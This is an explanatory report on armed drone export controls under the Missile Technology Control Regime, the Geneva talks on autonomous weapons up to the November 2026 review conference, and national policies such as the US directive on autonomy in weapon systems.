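No court or legislature has authority over all the countries that sell armed drones. The main limit on sales of the largest drones is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which a group of industrial countries set up in April 1987. Its members agree to restrain exports of missiles and other uncrewed systems that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The 35 members include the United States, Russia and Turkey. China, Iran and Israel have not joined, although Israel follows the guidelines voluntarily, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

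### A missile rule that also covers aircraft

The strictest limits apply to Category I systems, which are rockets and uncrewed aircraft able to carry at least 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 kilometres. The MTCR guidelines set "a strong presumption to deny" such exports. A government may approve one on "rare occasions", but only if the buyer's government gives binding assurances about its use and the seller takes responsibility for making sure the buyer keeps them. The guidelines rule out exporting factories for Category I systems. Uncrewed aircraft with the same range but a smaller payload fall into Category II, where governments have more freedom.

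The MTCR's founders were thinking mainly of missiles, but its guidelines apply to every delivery system "other than manned aircraft", and its Category I list includes both cruise missiles and reconnaissance drones. The American MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven drone that can carry about 1,700 kilograms, is therefore in Category I. An F-16 fighter carries several times as much and flies much faster, but the guidelines do not cover it because it has a pilot.

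A drone can belong in Category I even if its advertised payload is too small to qualify, because its owner can load less fuel and more weapons. Suppose a drone can lift a combined 700 kilograms of fuel and weapons, burns a quarter of a kilogram of fuel per kilometre, and is advertised with 350 kilograms of weapons. If its owner loads 500 kilograms of weapons instead, 200 kilograms remain for fuel, enough for 800 kilometres. The regime measures range one way, so this drone is well over the limit.

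The MTCR guidelines leave the decision to approve a sale to each government's "sole and sovereign judgement". By the MTCR's own account, the regime is not a treaty and creates no legal obligations. It also has no formal mechanism to ensure compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*. Breaches are fairly easy to detect, since armies show off new drones at parades and satellites photograph them at air bases, but a breach carries no penalty even when it is detected. The seller's government can block an export by refusing a license, but it may want the sale as much as the manufacturer does.

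Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) need consensus to change its rules or, according to its *Membership* page, to admit new members. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022) found that consensus had become even harder to reach since Russia invaded Ukraine, a fellow member.

### Buyers turn to China

The United States long reserved its armed drones for close allies. Britain began flying Reapers in 2007, and Washington approved armed ones for Italy in 2015. Washington turned away several Middle Eastern governments, including those of Jordan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and they bought from China instead. The table shows five of China's customers, based on *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), a list that the British campaign group Drone Wars UK maintains. MALE stands for "medium altitude, long endurance" and describes reusable drones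 like the Reaper.

| Buyer | First Chinese armed drones | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | CH-4s and Wing Loongs, ordered in 2014 | Contract for Turkish Akincis in 2023 |
| Iraq | Four to eight CH-4s, early 2015 | Larger Chinese CH-5s, seen in January 2026 |
| Nigeria | CH-3As, first seen in January 2015 | Chinese Wing Loong IIs in 2020, then Turkish TB2s |
| UAE | Wing Loong Is, 2015 | 20 Turkish TB2s, reported in 2022, then Akincis |
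| Jordan | Six CH-4Bs, 2016 | Put them up for sale |

The Chinese drones were not always good substitutes. A 2019 US military report suggested that only one of Iraq's CH-4s still worked, and Jordan was reportedly unhappy with how its CH-4s performed.

The State Department approved a sale of Reapers to the UAE in July 2020, but the Biden administration paused it after taking office. In September 2022, Turkish sources told Reuters that Turkey had delivered 20 drones to the UAE.

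### Turkey sells below the threshold, then above it

Turkey's best-known drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries about 150 kilograms, far below the Category I threshold, so Turkey can export it without overcoming a presumption of denial. Crisis Group's *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports* (2024) reports that the TB2 generally costs less or performs better than its rivals. Drone Wars UK counts 24 countries that have acquired their first armed MALE drones from Turkey since the start of 2021.

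The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted 69 sales of armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States to 40 countries between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65 percent of them, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent, according to CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024). Africa's share of the trade has grown quickly. CNAS found 84 transfers of military drones, armed or unarmed, to African countries since 1995, and 51 of them took place after the start of 2020.

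Forty-eight countries operated armed MALE drones in March 2025, according to Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025). The group's list for November 2026 has 54. Fewer countries may be able to fly such drones themselves, because foreign contractors or troops probably operate some of those in Libya and Somalia.

Turkey has since begun selling larger drones. The Akinci can carry more than a tonne, which puts it in Category I, yet Turkey has sold it to Azerbaijan, Burkina Faso, Mali, Morocco, Pakistan and the UAE. Sales to six countries are hard to reconcile with the guidelines, which allow Category I exports only on "rare occasions". Turkey has also agreed to produce Akincis jointly in Saudi Arabia, although the guidelines rule out exporting Category I factories. Other members have no way under the regime to stop this. The regime is therefore weak partly because of what its own members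 sell, and admitting China would not change that.

SIPRI counted 16,822 military drones exported worldwide from 2022 to 2025, according to Shafaq News' *US and Iran account for 86% of military drone exports*. About 97 percent were single-use weapons that fly into their targets. The United States supplied 7,593 drones, nearly all to Ukraine, and Iran supplied 6,800, nearly all to Russia. Turkey exported only 381, but to 28 countries, while the United States and China each supplied 10 countries. Turkey exported 281 of the 486 larger, reusable drones.

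Nearly all of Iran's exports were Shahed-136s, which carry a warhead of roughly 50 kilograms for more than 1,000 kilometres. A limit that starts at payloads of 500 kilograms hardly restricts them, and Iran is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime anyway. SIPRI (2026) notes that one-way attack drones are becoming more like short-range missiles, which makes them harder to regulate.

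### The 2016 declaration

In October 2016 the United States tried to bring more countries into an agreement on armed drones of every size. The U.S. State Department's *Joint Declaration* (2016) on exporting and using them warned that misuse could fuel conflict and help terrorists, and called for openness about exports. AIN's *U.S., Other Nations Sign Declaration on Armed Drone Exports* (2016) reported that a State Department spokesman called the declaration a "political commitment" and said talks on detailed standards would begin the following spring.

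Forty-four countries at first joined the United States in the declaration, including Britain, Germany, Nigeria and Serbia. By late October the number had reached 48, *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade* (Jensen, 2016) reported, but China, Israel, France and the UAE had stayed out. So had Russia and Brazil, according to The Express Tribune's *US, other countries issue declaration on export, use of armed drones*. Turkey is not among the first 44 in the list published by JD Supra, a legal news site. Many actual or potential buyers therefore supported the declaration, but it lacked the two countries that would make nine in ten of the sales CNAS counted.

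An article in Lawfare, an American publication on security law, supported the declaration as a first step but conceded that it might do little to limit the spread of drones. It urged the United States to win over all the major exporters, because a buyer that turned to China or Israel would also escape American oversight of how it used its drones.

Fifty-three countries eventually supported the declaration. In September 2017 campaign groups issued a joint statement, published by Amnesty International, asking them to turn the declaration's principles into clear commitments and to create a process for reviewing whether countries kept them. The talks led to no binding agreement, and according to SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, armed drones still have no treaty of their own. Nigeria was one of the declaration's signatories. In December 2023 its forces killed at least 85 civilians in a drone strike on a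 religious festival. Nigeria's president ordered an investigation, but the other signatories had no agreed procedure for investigating the strike.

### The United States rereads the rule

In 2018 the United States asked the other MTCR members to relax the limits on slower drones (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*). The members did not reach consensus, so in July 2020 the United States changed its own policy to treat a Category I drone as Category II if its top speed was below 800 kilometres per hour. The change covers the Reaper, but many cruise missiles fly faster than the limit.

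Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state responsible for the policy, defended the change in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) as a responsible way to apply the presumption of denial. The Arms Control Association noted in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* that the change followed years of lobbying by American weapons manufacturers. Both accounts can be true, because a slow drone that returns to base is a poor substitute for a nuclear missile and is also profitable to export.

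The Biden administration kept the policy and in January 2025 allowed more flexibility for Category I exports. On 15 September 2025 the Trump administration went further and announced that it would review drone exports much as it does exports of crewed fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that an official said the United States would become the leading supplier of drones rather than leave the market to Turkish and Chinese rivals. The Jerusalem Post reported that the change cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s.

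The comparison with fighters is partly persuasive. If the United States can sell a country F-16s, refusing it a slower aircraft with a smaller payload does little to prevent nuclear war. But anyone could apply the old rule by checking whether an aircraft had a pilot, how much it could carry and how far it could fly. Air Force Times' *How Washington's drone policy is catching up to reality*, which welcomed the change, noted that the government had not made clear which drones it would sell or to whom. Other members can now reinterpret the guidelines for their own products too, and the United States will find it awkward to object.

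The United States loosened its export policy again in 2026, mainly for smaller civilian drones. In January the Commerce Department let companies export some of them to more allied countries without a licence. In August it raised the flight time at which national security controls begin, from 30 minutes to three hours, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls*. Its reasons included the competitiveness of American manufacturers and the availability of similar drones elsewhere. Neither rule lifted the department's missile controls on drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements For Certain Civil UAV Exports* (2026) and Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs*. Commerce's regulations therefore still include the MTCR threshold, which another department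 has largely found grounds not to apply.

China also has national controls, which, like the United States, it can change without other countries' agreement. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) reported that from 18 November China would tighten licensing for some higher-risk drones and parts and simplify exports of others that have become common in civilian use.

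### Did restraint keep drones rare or only move the sales?

Critics of the MTCR argue that American restraint let other countries take the market. The Mitchell Institute (2021), which promotes American air power, wrote that export limits were driving security partners "into the arms of China". CNAS blames American adherence to the regime for the rise of Chinese and Turkish competitors. Saudi Arabia and the UAE fit this account well, since both wanted American drones but bought Chinese and Turkish ones.

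It fits many of Turkey's other customers less well. Croatia paid about $95 million for six TB2s with weapons, maintenance and training, or about $16 million per drone. Canada's contract for 11 American SkyGuardians, with ground stations and initial weapons, comes to about $164 million per drone. The packages differ, but a tenfold gap suggests that Togo or Djibouti would not have bought American drones under any reading of the rule, and that Turkey would probably have won those customers anyway.

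Defenders of the Missile Technology Control Regime can point to its reputation for slowing or stopping several missile programmes, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. For drones, their best evidence is the delay between the first US armed drone strike in Afghanistan, in November 2001, and the Gulf states' acquisition of Chinese models in about 2015. The regime's payload limit may even have influenced China, which is not a member but advertised the Wing Loong II with a payload of 480 kilograms, just under the limit. That restraint is fading, since the Chinese CH-5s in Iraq can carry about a tonne.

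Refusing a sale can delay a purchase even if the buyer eventually finds another supplier. Suppose the United States refuses ten countries and nine eventually buy an equivalent drone elsewhere. The refusals achieve very little if all nine buy within a year, but they cause 54 years of delay in total if each country waits six years. Judging by the record, the refusals seem to have delayed the Middle Eastern buyers somewhat and left them with worse drones at first, but these buyers were able to replace almost all the refused sales once Turkey entered the market.

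To answer this more firmly, researchers would need a dated list of refused requests to match against later purchases. Governments rarely publish their refusals, so the datasets mostly show completed sales. The looser American rules offer another test. If restraint only shifted sales to other sellers, American exports should now grow at the expense of Turkey and China, while the number of countries with large drones should stay about the same. If restraint slowed the spread of these drones, that number should rise faster than before.

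Researchers learned little from the 2020 change because the United States still rarely exported armed drones in the three years that followed. That suggests price, slow delivery and politics held back sales as much as the MTCR did. The effects of the 2025 change will take years to appear in the data, since Canada and Germany do not expect the American drones they have already ordered until 2028. Saudi Arabia may provide an earlier sign. If it buys the MQ-9s and cuts its Akinci order, the American sale will have replaced a Turkish one. If it buys the MQ-9s and keeps its full Akinci order, looser rules will have added more than 100 large armed drones to the region.

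## Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of talks under the consensus rule

A person chooses the targets for most armed drones on sale today, but an autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed rules for such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so one objection blocks a proposal. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write a text on autonomous weapons but did not settle whether it will be legally binding.

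### From informal meetings to a draft

The parties took up the subject in 2013, when they asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists such meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 the convention's Fifth Review Conference set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which any party can attend.

By 2019 the group had agreed on some general principles, including that humans remain responsible for the use of these weapons. Supporters of a treaty hoped that the next review conference, in December 2021, would go further. The conference sent the subject back to the experts after Russia, the United States and others resisted binding rules, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Switzerland, also speaking for Germany, regretted that some countries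 had misused the consensus rule.

In 2023 the parties gave the group a more exact task, which the agenda in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) repeats. The group was to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and to do so "without prejudging its nature". An instrument could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could work on the same draft.

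The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, who kept revising a "rolling text". Support for moving from this text to treaty negotiations grew late in the talks. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states in favour rose from just over 40 at the start of the March 2026 session to more than 70 by the end of the week, after a group of African states joined them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 by September, including 70 parties to the convention, or 55 percent of its members.

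### How one state can stop the rest

Consensus does not require anyone to vote yes. The chair asks whether there are objections and, if nobody speaks, declares the text adopted.

If each of the 128 parties independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 percent. Under a two-thirds rule, the same text would almost certainly pass. Allied governments tend to agree or object together, so the real odds under consensus are probably better than 28 percent, though they are still much worse than under a two-thirds vote.

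The rule also weakens the texts that pass. On a scale from 0 (no new limits) to 10 (a complete ban), if 127 states would accept anything up to 8 and one would accept nothing above 3, the group can adopt nothing stronger than a 3. The majority's only other option is to write a treaty in another forum, which gives the reluctant state a reason to offer just enough to keep the others from leaving. Russia has a veto in the CCW that it would lack in most other forums. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, it called the convention the best platform for the subject and other forums "counterproductive".

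States can use the veto on procedure too. The parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report. Brazil (2025) complained that procedural disputes had prevented any substantive discussion for the third year in a row.

A state that doesn't want to block a text can accept it and record its own interpretation. Türkiye did this on 4 September 2026, a few hours before the experts adopted their report. According to a UN transcript, its delegate said that the elements create no new obligations and that the word "must" only restates duties each state already has. The delegate added that the work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Other states don't have to share this reading, but Türkiye can cite it later.

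Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using the rule to block treaty negotiations. The rule's one real success came in 1995, when the same convention banned laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. Armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers because they had other ways to disable soldiers, whereas autonomy could improve many kinds of weapon at once.

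### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September. The text is not binding. It defines the weapons, calls for human judgement and control over them, and lists ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

The definition depends on what a system can do. Before the group adopted the text, In den Bosch stated for the record that, as he understood it, a system counts if it "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging targets without an operator stepping in, whatever its main function or its designers' intent. The group had considered definitions based on purpose but did not adopt them. A ship's gun built to shoot down missiles would therefore probably count if it can choose and hit targets by itself, as would a drone that normally waits for an operator's approval but has a mode in which it does not.

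The chair's explanation implies an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets" that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves. If an officer finds four tanks in a wood and sends a drone against those four, the drone would fall outside the definition. If she orders it to search the valley and attack any tank it finds, it is an autonomous weapon. The December 2025 draft (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) contained no such exception. The exception's limits are unclear, because an officer can also identify an entire tank battalion spread over 20 kilometres, and the drone's software would then have to do much the same searching as in the valley.

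The December draft was fairly practical about human control. It said states should limit what types of target a system can attack by itself, where, for how long and how many times. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement, and someone should be able to switch it off in time. A commander could comply by letting a drone search ten square kilometres for two hours and attack at most three radar vehicles, without approving each attack. Türkiye stated for the record that the final text does not require constant direct control either.

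The central phrase seems to have changed. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while the chair and Türkiye described the final version as referring to "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control", so a government might argue that software can supply the control as long as a person supplies the judgement. The United States had objected to the older phrase. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it considered the phrase a new term that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, does not require, and one that states understood in different ways.

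The measures to reduce risk apply throughout a weapon's life. In the December draft they included legal reviews, realistic testing, operator training, and steps against data bias and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In the final week the chair replaced a requirement to ensure that people understand the weapon with a requirement that it be understandable, explaining that actual understanding is difficult to ensure. An army could meet the new requirement by writing a clear manual, even if its operators never read it.

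States and people remain responsible because responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine. Under the December draft, states were also to have effective ways of investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law. On 3 September the chair shortened one of the last paragraphs, apparently this one, to avoid "interfering in internal matters".

### What the December draft had and the final text lacks

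The table lists each point in the December draft and what had happened to it by September. It relies on the chair's explanations, Human Rights Watch (2026) and the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which examines the July version.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making and selling | States "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that cannot be used lawfully | The chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September |
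| Design and development | Designers and developers must take the rules into account | Gone from the final text |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Gone from the final text |
| Scope | International law, humanitarian law in particular | Humanitarian law only |
| Targets | Only "military objects", within a defined area | Limit on targets gone by July |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not mentioned | Added by July, gone from the final text |

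The last row shows that some deleted text was later restored. In January, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, some participants complained that earlier language on predictability was missing from the December draft. The language returned in the July draft and was then removed again. Predictability matters because a commander has to judge an attack beforehand. If a drone recognises tanks correctly 95 times in 100 on dry ground but only 60 times in snow, she can use it lawfully only if somebody has measured the difference and told her.

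Human Rights Watch (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the changes, but it does not match each deletion to a government. Austria said that "a few delegations" had proposed many of the changes at the last minute. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States wanted flexibility in how states exercise human judgement. The chair said the paragraph on making and selling was removed because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but accepted it.

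That deletion may matter more than the others. A rule on use takes effect only in wartime, when outsiders can see very little, while a rule on manufacture or transfer also applies in peacetime, at factories and export offices where governments already issue and refuse licences. Armenia had asked for a passage on transfers and the risk that weapons end up with someone else, but the 3 September draft did not include one.

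### The October vote and the November conference

In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed a resolution calling for negotiations, with 163 states in favour, 5 against and 9 abstaining. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

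Two years earlier, 166 states had supported an Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia had opposed it. That resolution set up a meeting in New York, so supporting it committed a government to less than supporting the new one did. Even so, the opposition now included the United States, which has the largest military budget in the world. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and the new one could not change the voting rule in Geneva.

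The Seventh Review Conference opened there on Monday 16 November. Before it began, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The United States had proposed that the experts spend five more years on a non-binding instrument. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, had suggested two years to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, an American newsletter that compares press accounts.

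Russia stopped the conference before it could discuss any of this. It refused to accept the agenda unless observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, spoke only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, according to the German news agency DPA, cited in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Delegates therefore spent much of the week in closed informal talks. On Thursday Russia asked for changes to the draft report, some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

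The talks ran past their Friday deadline. *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, an AFP report carried by HeadTopics, describes a late draft of a "framework protocol". The protocol would mainly have set out how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons and, where appropriate, developed further rules. One diplomat said that only one delegation was still actively opposing negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, doubted that Russia was alone and suggested that other countries were hiding behind it.

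The conference agreed on a two-year mandate shortly before five on Saturday morning. Thöni told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Under the mandate, states are instead "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, as quoted in a Guardian account republished in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. The experts will also recommend the instrument's legal status, which could be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

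In the compromise, the treaty's supporters kept the two-year deadline but lost the word "negotiate". The United States, which had asked for five years, accepted two but avoided a commitment to binding law. Russia kept its veto over the instrument, because the experts must also work by consensus. WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could also look half empty. The procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how well states were following the convention's existing rules, which is the main reason for holding such a conference.

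### Why the Red Cross wants new law

The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot predict. It would limit the rest mainly to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships.

For attacks on objects, the Red Cross wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets whose status rarely changes. A tank will almost certainly still be a military target tomorrow, but a civilian bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target only while it carries them. Suppose an officer programs a weapon at noon to attack the bus, the soldiers get off at one, and the weapon finds the bus at two with schoolchildren on board. The officer's choice was lawful at noon, but nobody checked whether the bus was still a lawful target at two.

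People's status can change even faster. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands becomes protected within a second, and a wounded soldier may be protected without giving any signal. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It also warns that police forces might use such weapons once they exist, and that armed groups might acquire or misuse them.

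Austria adds that without common rules each government will interpret the law in its own way. Its delegate told the September meeting that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the disagreements that remained after three years. Supporters of a treaty also point to the speed of change, since a rule is easier to accept before armies have bought the weapons it forbids.

### Why the United States, Russia and Israel call existing law sufficient

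The law of armed conflict already forbids attacks on civilians, indiscriminate weapons and disproportionate harm, whatever the technology. The United States argues from this that a new treaty is unnecessary. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, which cites Newsweek's account of the American paper, the United States also argues that governments can adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create a separate set of rules for the states that ratified it. The United States further argues that no one has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that discouraging autonomous functions could cost civilian lives because they can make attacks more accurate.

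A treaty of the kind the Red Cross wants could still allow a guided missile to recognise a school bus in its path and turn away, which would make the missile safer. The treaty would restrict how a weapon chooses targets, not how it avoids hitting civilians. The argument about speed also seems inconsistent with a plan that would take five years, when the other side wanted to finish in one or two. The concern about separate sets of rules is stronger, as the landmine treaty shows.

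The United States told the experts that existing law does not require human control. Supporters of a treaty can also use this argument for their side, because if it is correct, existing law does not guarantee the human control that most governments say they want.

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons have large advantages. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. That discretion protects military secrets and lets armies adapt control to very different weapons, but it also leaves each government to judge its own conduct.

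Israel has signalled that it opposes binding rules, and it voted against the October resolution. In Geneva it has focused on the definition of autonomous weapons. According to a UN transcript, during the final week in September it welcomed the addition of the words "with lethal force", saying they properly reflected the focus on lethal systems. A narrower definition would exempt more weapons from any rules that follow.

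### Where the Europeans stand, and China

News reports conflict on whether some European governments support binding rules. The Guardian listed Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the states that opposed a new binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement, but it also reported that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one. NPR, the American public broadcaster, counted France, Germany and Italy among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules.

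Brazil delivered the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) on behalf of 39 parties, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. In its official paper, UN (2025), the same group called the draft a sufficient basis for completing the experts' task and said it was ready to move towards negotiations. A year later, France reminded the experts that they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty and that the text was only a collection of elements. In November, France tried to win support for an instrument with some binding and some non-binding parts.

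France and Germany were therefore willing to negotiate, but this did not commit them to a fully binding text. The Guardian and NPR could each have stressed a different half of this position. Britain did not join the 2025 statement. In September 2026 it called for a new mandate that could "command broad support" and preserve the consensus, but did not say that the result should be binding. Türkiye was much plainer and rejected a binding treaty.

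The best argument for a non-binding text is that more armies would follow it. A guideline that the United States, Türkiye and South Korea build into their training could affect more weapons than a treaty signed only by states without such weapons. It would also be easier to revise after the first serious accident. But a state that ignores a guideline breaks no law, so other states would have weaker grounds for penalizing it.

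China abstained in October and has kept its position open, which Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In September China said that it supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. In 2022 it told the experts that states should ban autonomous weapons with a set of extreme features, such as operating with no human involvement and being impossible to switch off. Few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off, so a ban this narrow would hardly restrict China's own programmes. China can fairly reply that a strict rule would achieve less than a modest one if the major powers would accept only the modest one.

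### A treaty without the major powers

States frustrated by a veto can write a treaty outside the CCW, and they have done so for two weapons it had failed to ban. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban, and they finished it in less than a year. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, after the CCW's 2006 review conference declined to start negotiations on them.

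| | Anti-personnel landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Text adopted | 1997 | 2008 |
| In force | 1999 | 2010 |
| Members | About 160 | About 110 |
| States that never joined | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, North Korea, South Korea and others | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Ukraine, Türkiye, Brazil and others |
| Withdrawals | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026, Poland in February 2026 | Lithuania in March 2025 |

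The treaties changed what their members and some outsiders did. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States never joined that treaty, but it almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines after 1991. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them, citing weak orders and the political climate. Stern reported in 2021 that campaigners wanted to repeat this approach for autonomous weapons, with willing states agreeing first and putting pressure on the rest.

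The war in Ukraine showed the limits of that pressure. Russia has used both weapons on a large scale. The United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in 2024. None of the three countries belonged to the cluster munition treaty. Ukraine did belong to the landmine treaty, but in July 2025 it announced it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for this.

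The five states that left the landmine treaty all border Russia. A state that keeps the rule while its neighbour breaks it gets the worst result in the prisoner's dilemma, and these governments decided they were in that position. The treaty allows members to leave on six months' notice, so they left without breaking it. About 160 states have stayed, but most of them do not expect to fight Russia.

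An autonomous weapons treaty would probably start with similar gaps. The United States, China and Türkiye all export armed drones, but one opposes binding rules, another rejects a binding treaty and the third has not committed itself. Armies may also find autonomy harder to give up than mines. Governments can count mines and blow them up in front of witnesses. Outsiders would find it much harder to check whether a country's drones need human approval to attack, because a software update may be enough to remove that requirement.

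Stigma might still work, particularly on companies and on allies that train together. The landmine campaign also had photographs of injured children and doctors who could say what had caused the injuries. A victim of a drone strike usually cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target, so campaigners would have less evidence to show.

States could also draft a treaty in the CCW and adopt it elsewhere. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that worked by consensus. Within a week its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. If the experts write a strong text by 2028 and one state vetoes it, the 163 states that voted for negotiations in October could also take it to the General Assembly. Russia and China both abstained in the 2013 vote on the Arms Trade Treaty, and only China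 has since joined, in 2020.

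## National policies and voluntary declarations on military robots

Until the Geneva talks produce an agreement, each government decides for itself how much control its soldiers must keep over an autonomous weapon. The United States, Britain, China and Russia all accept human control over force in principle, but their rules differ so much that the same weapon could need two rounds of senior approval in the United States and not count as autonomous in China.

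A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. An officer might mark an area of ten square kilometres on a map and launch the drone. Its software would then search that area for up to an hour and attack the first military vehicle it recognises, without a person approving the strike.

### The United States: two reviews and a waiver

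The US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) issued its policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Both *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) and its replacement, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), require that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association pointed out that neither version explains which levels are appropriate. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the revision added ethical principles, a flowchart and an advisory working group, but no major new limits.

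The 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon much as the Geneva text does. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is intended to attack only the individual targets or the "specific target group" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. The munition in the example searches for a class of vehicle, so it is autonomous. A munition built only to attack a convoy that the officer had already selected would be semi-autonomous and would not need the senior reviews.

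Three people must approve the autonomous version before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the munition will stay within the area and time the commander intended, and that it will break off the attack or seek an operator's input if it cannot. It needs a second review before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. By then, developers must have tested the munition under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool it, and lawyers must have reviewed it. An update that enabled it to attack boats as well would probably require both reviews again.

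Some weapons are exempt from senior review, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, as long as an operator supervises it and can stop it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive therefore sets a procedure for approving weapons rather than banning them, and once a munition passes, nobody has to check its target before it strikes.

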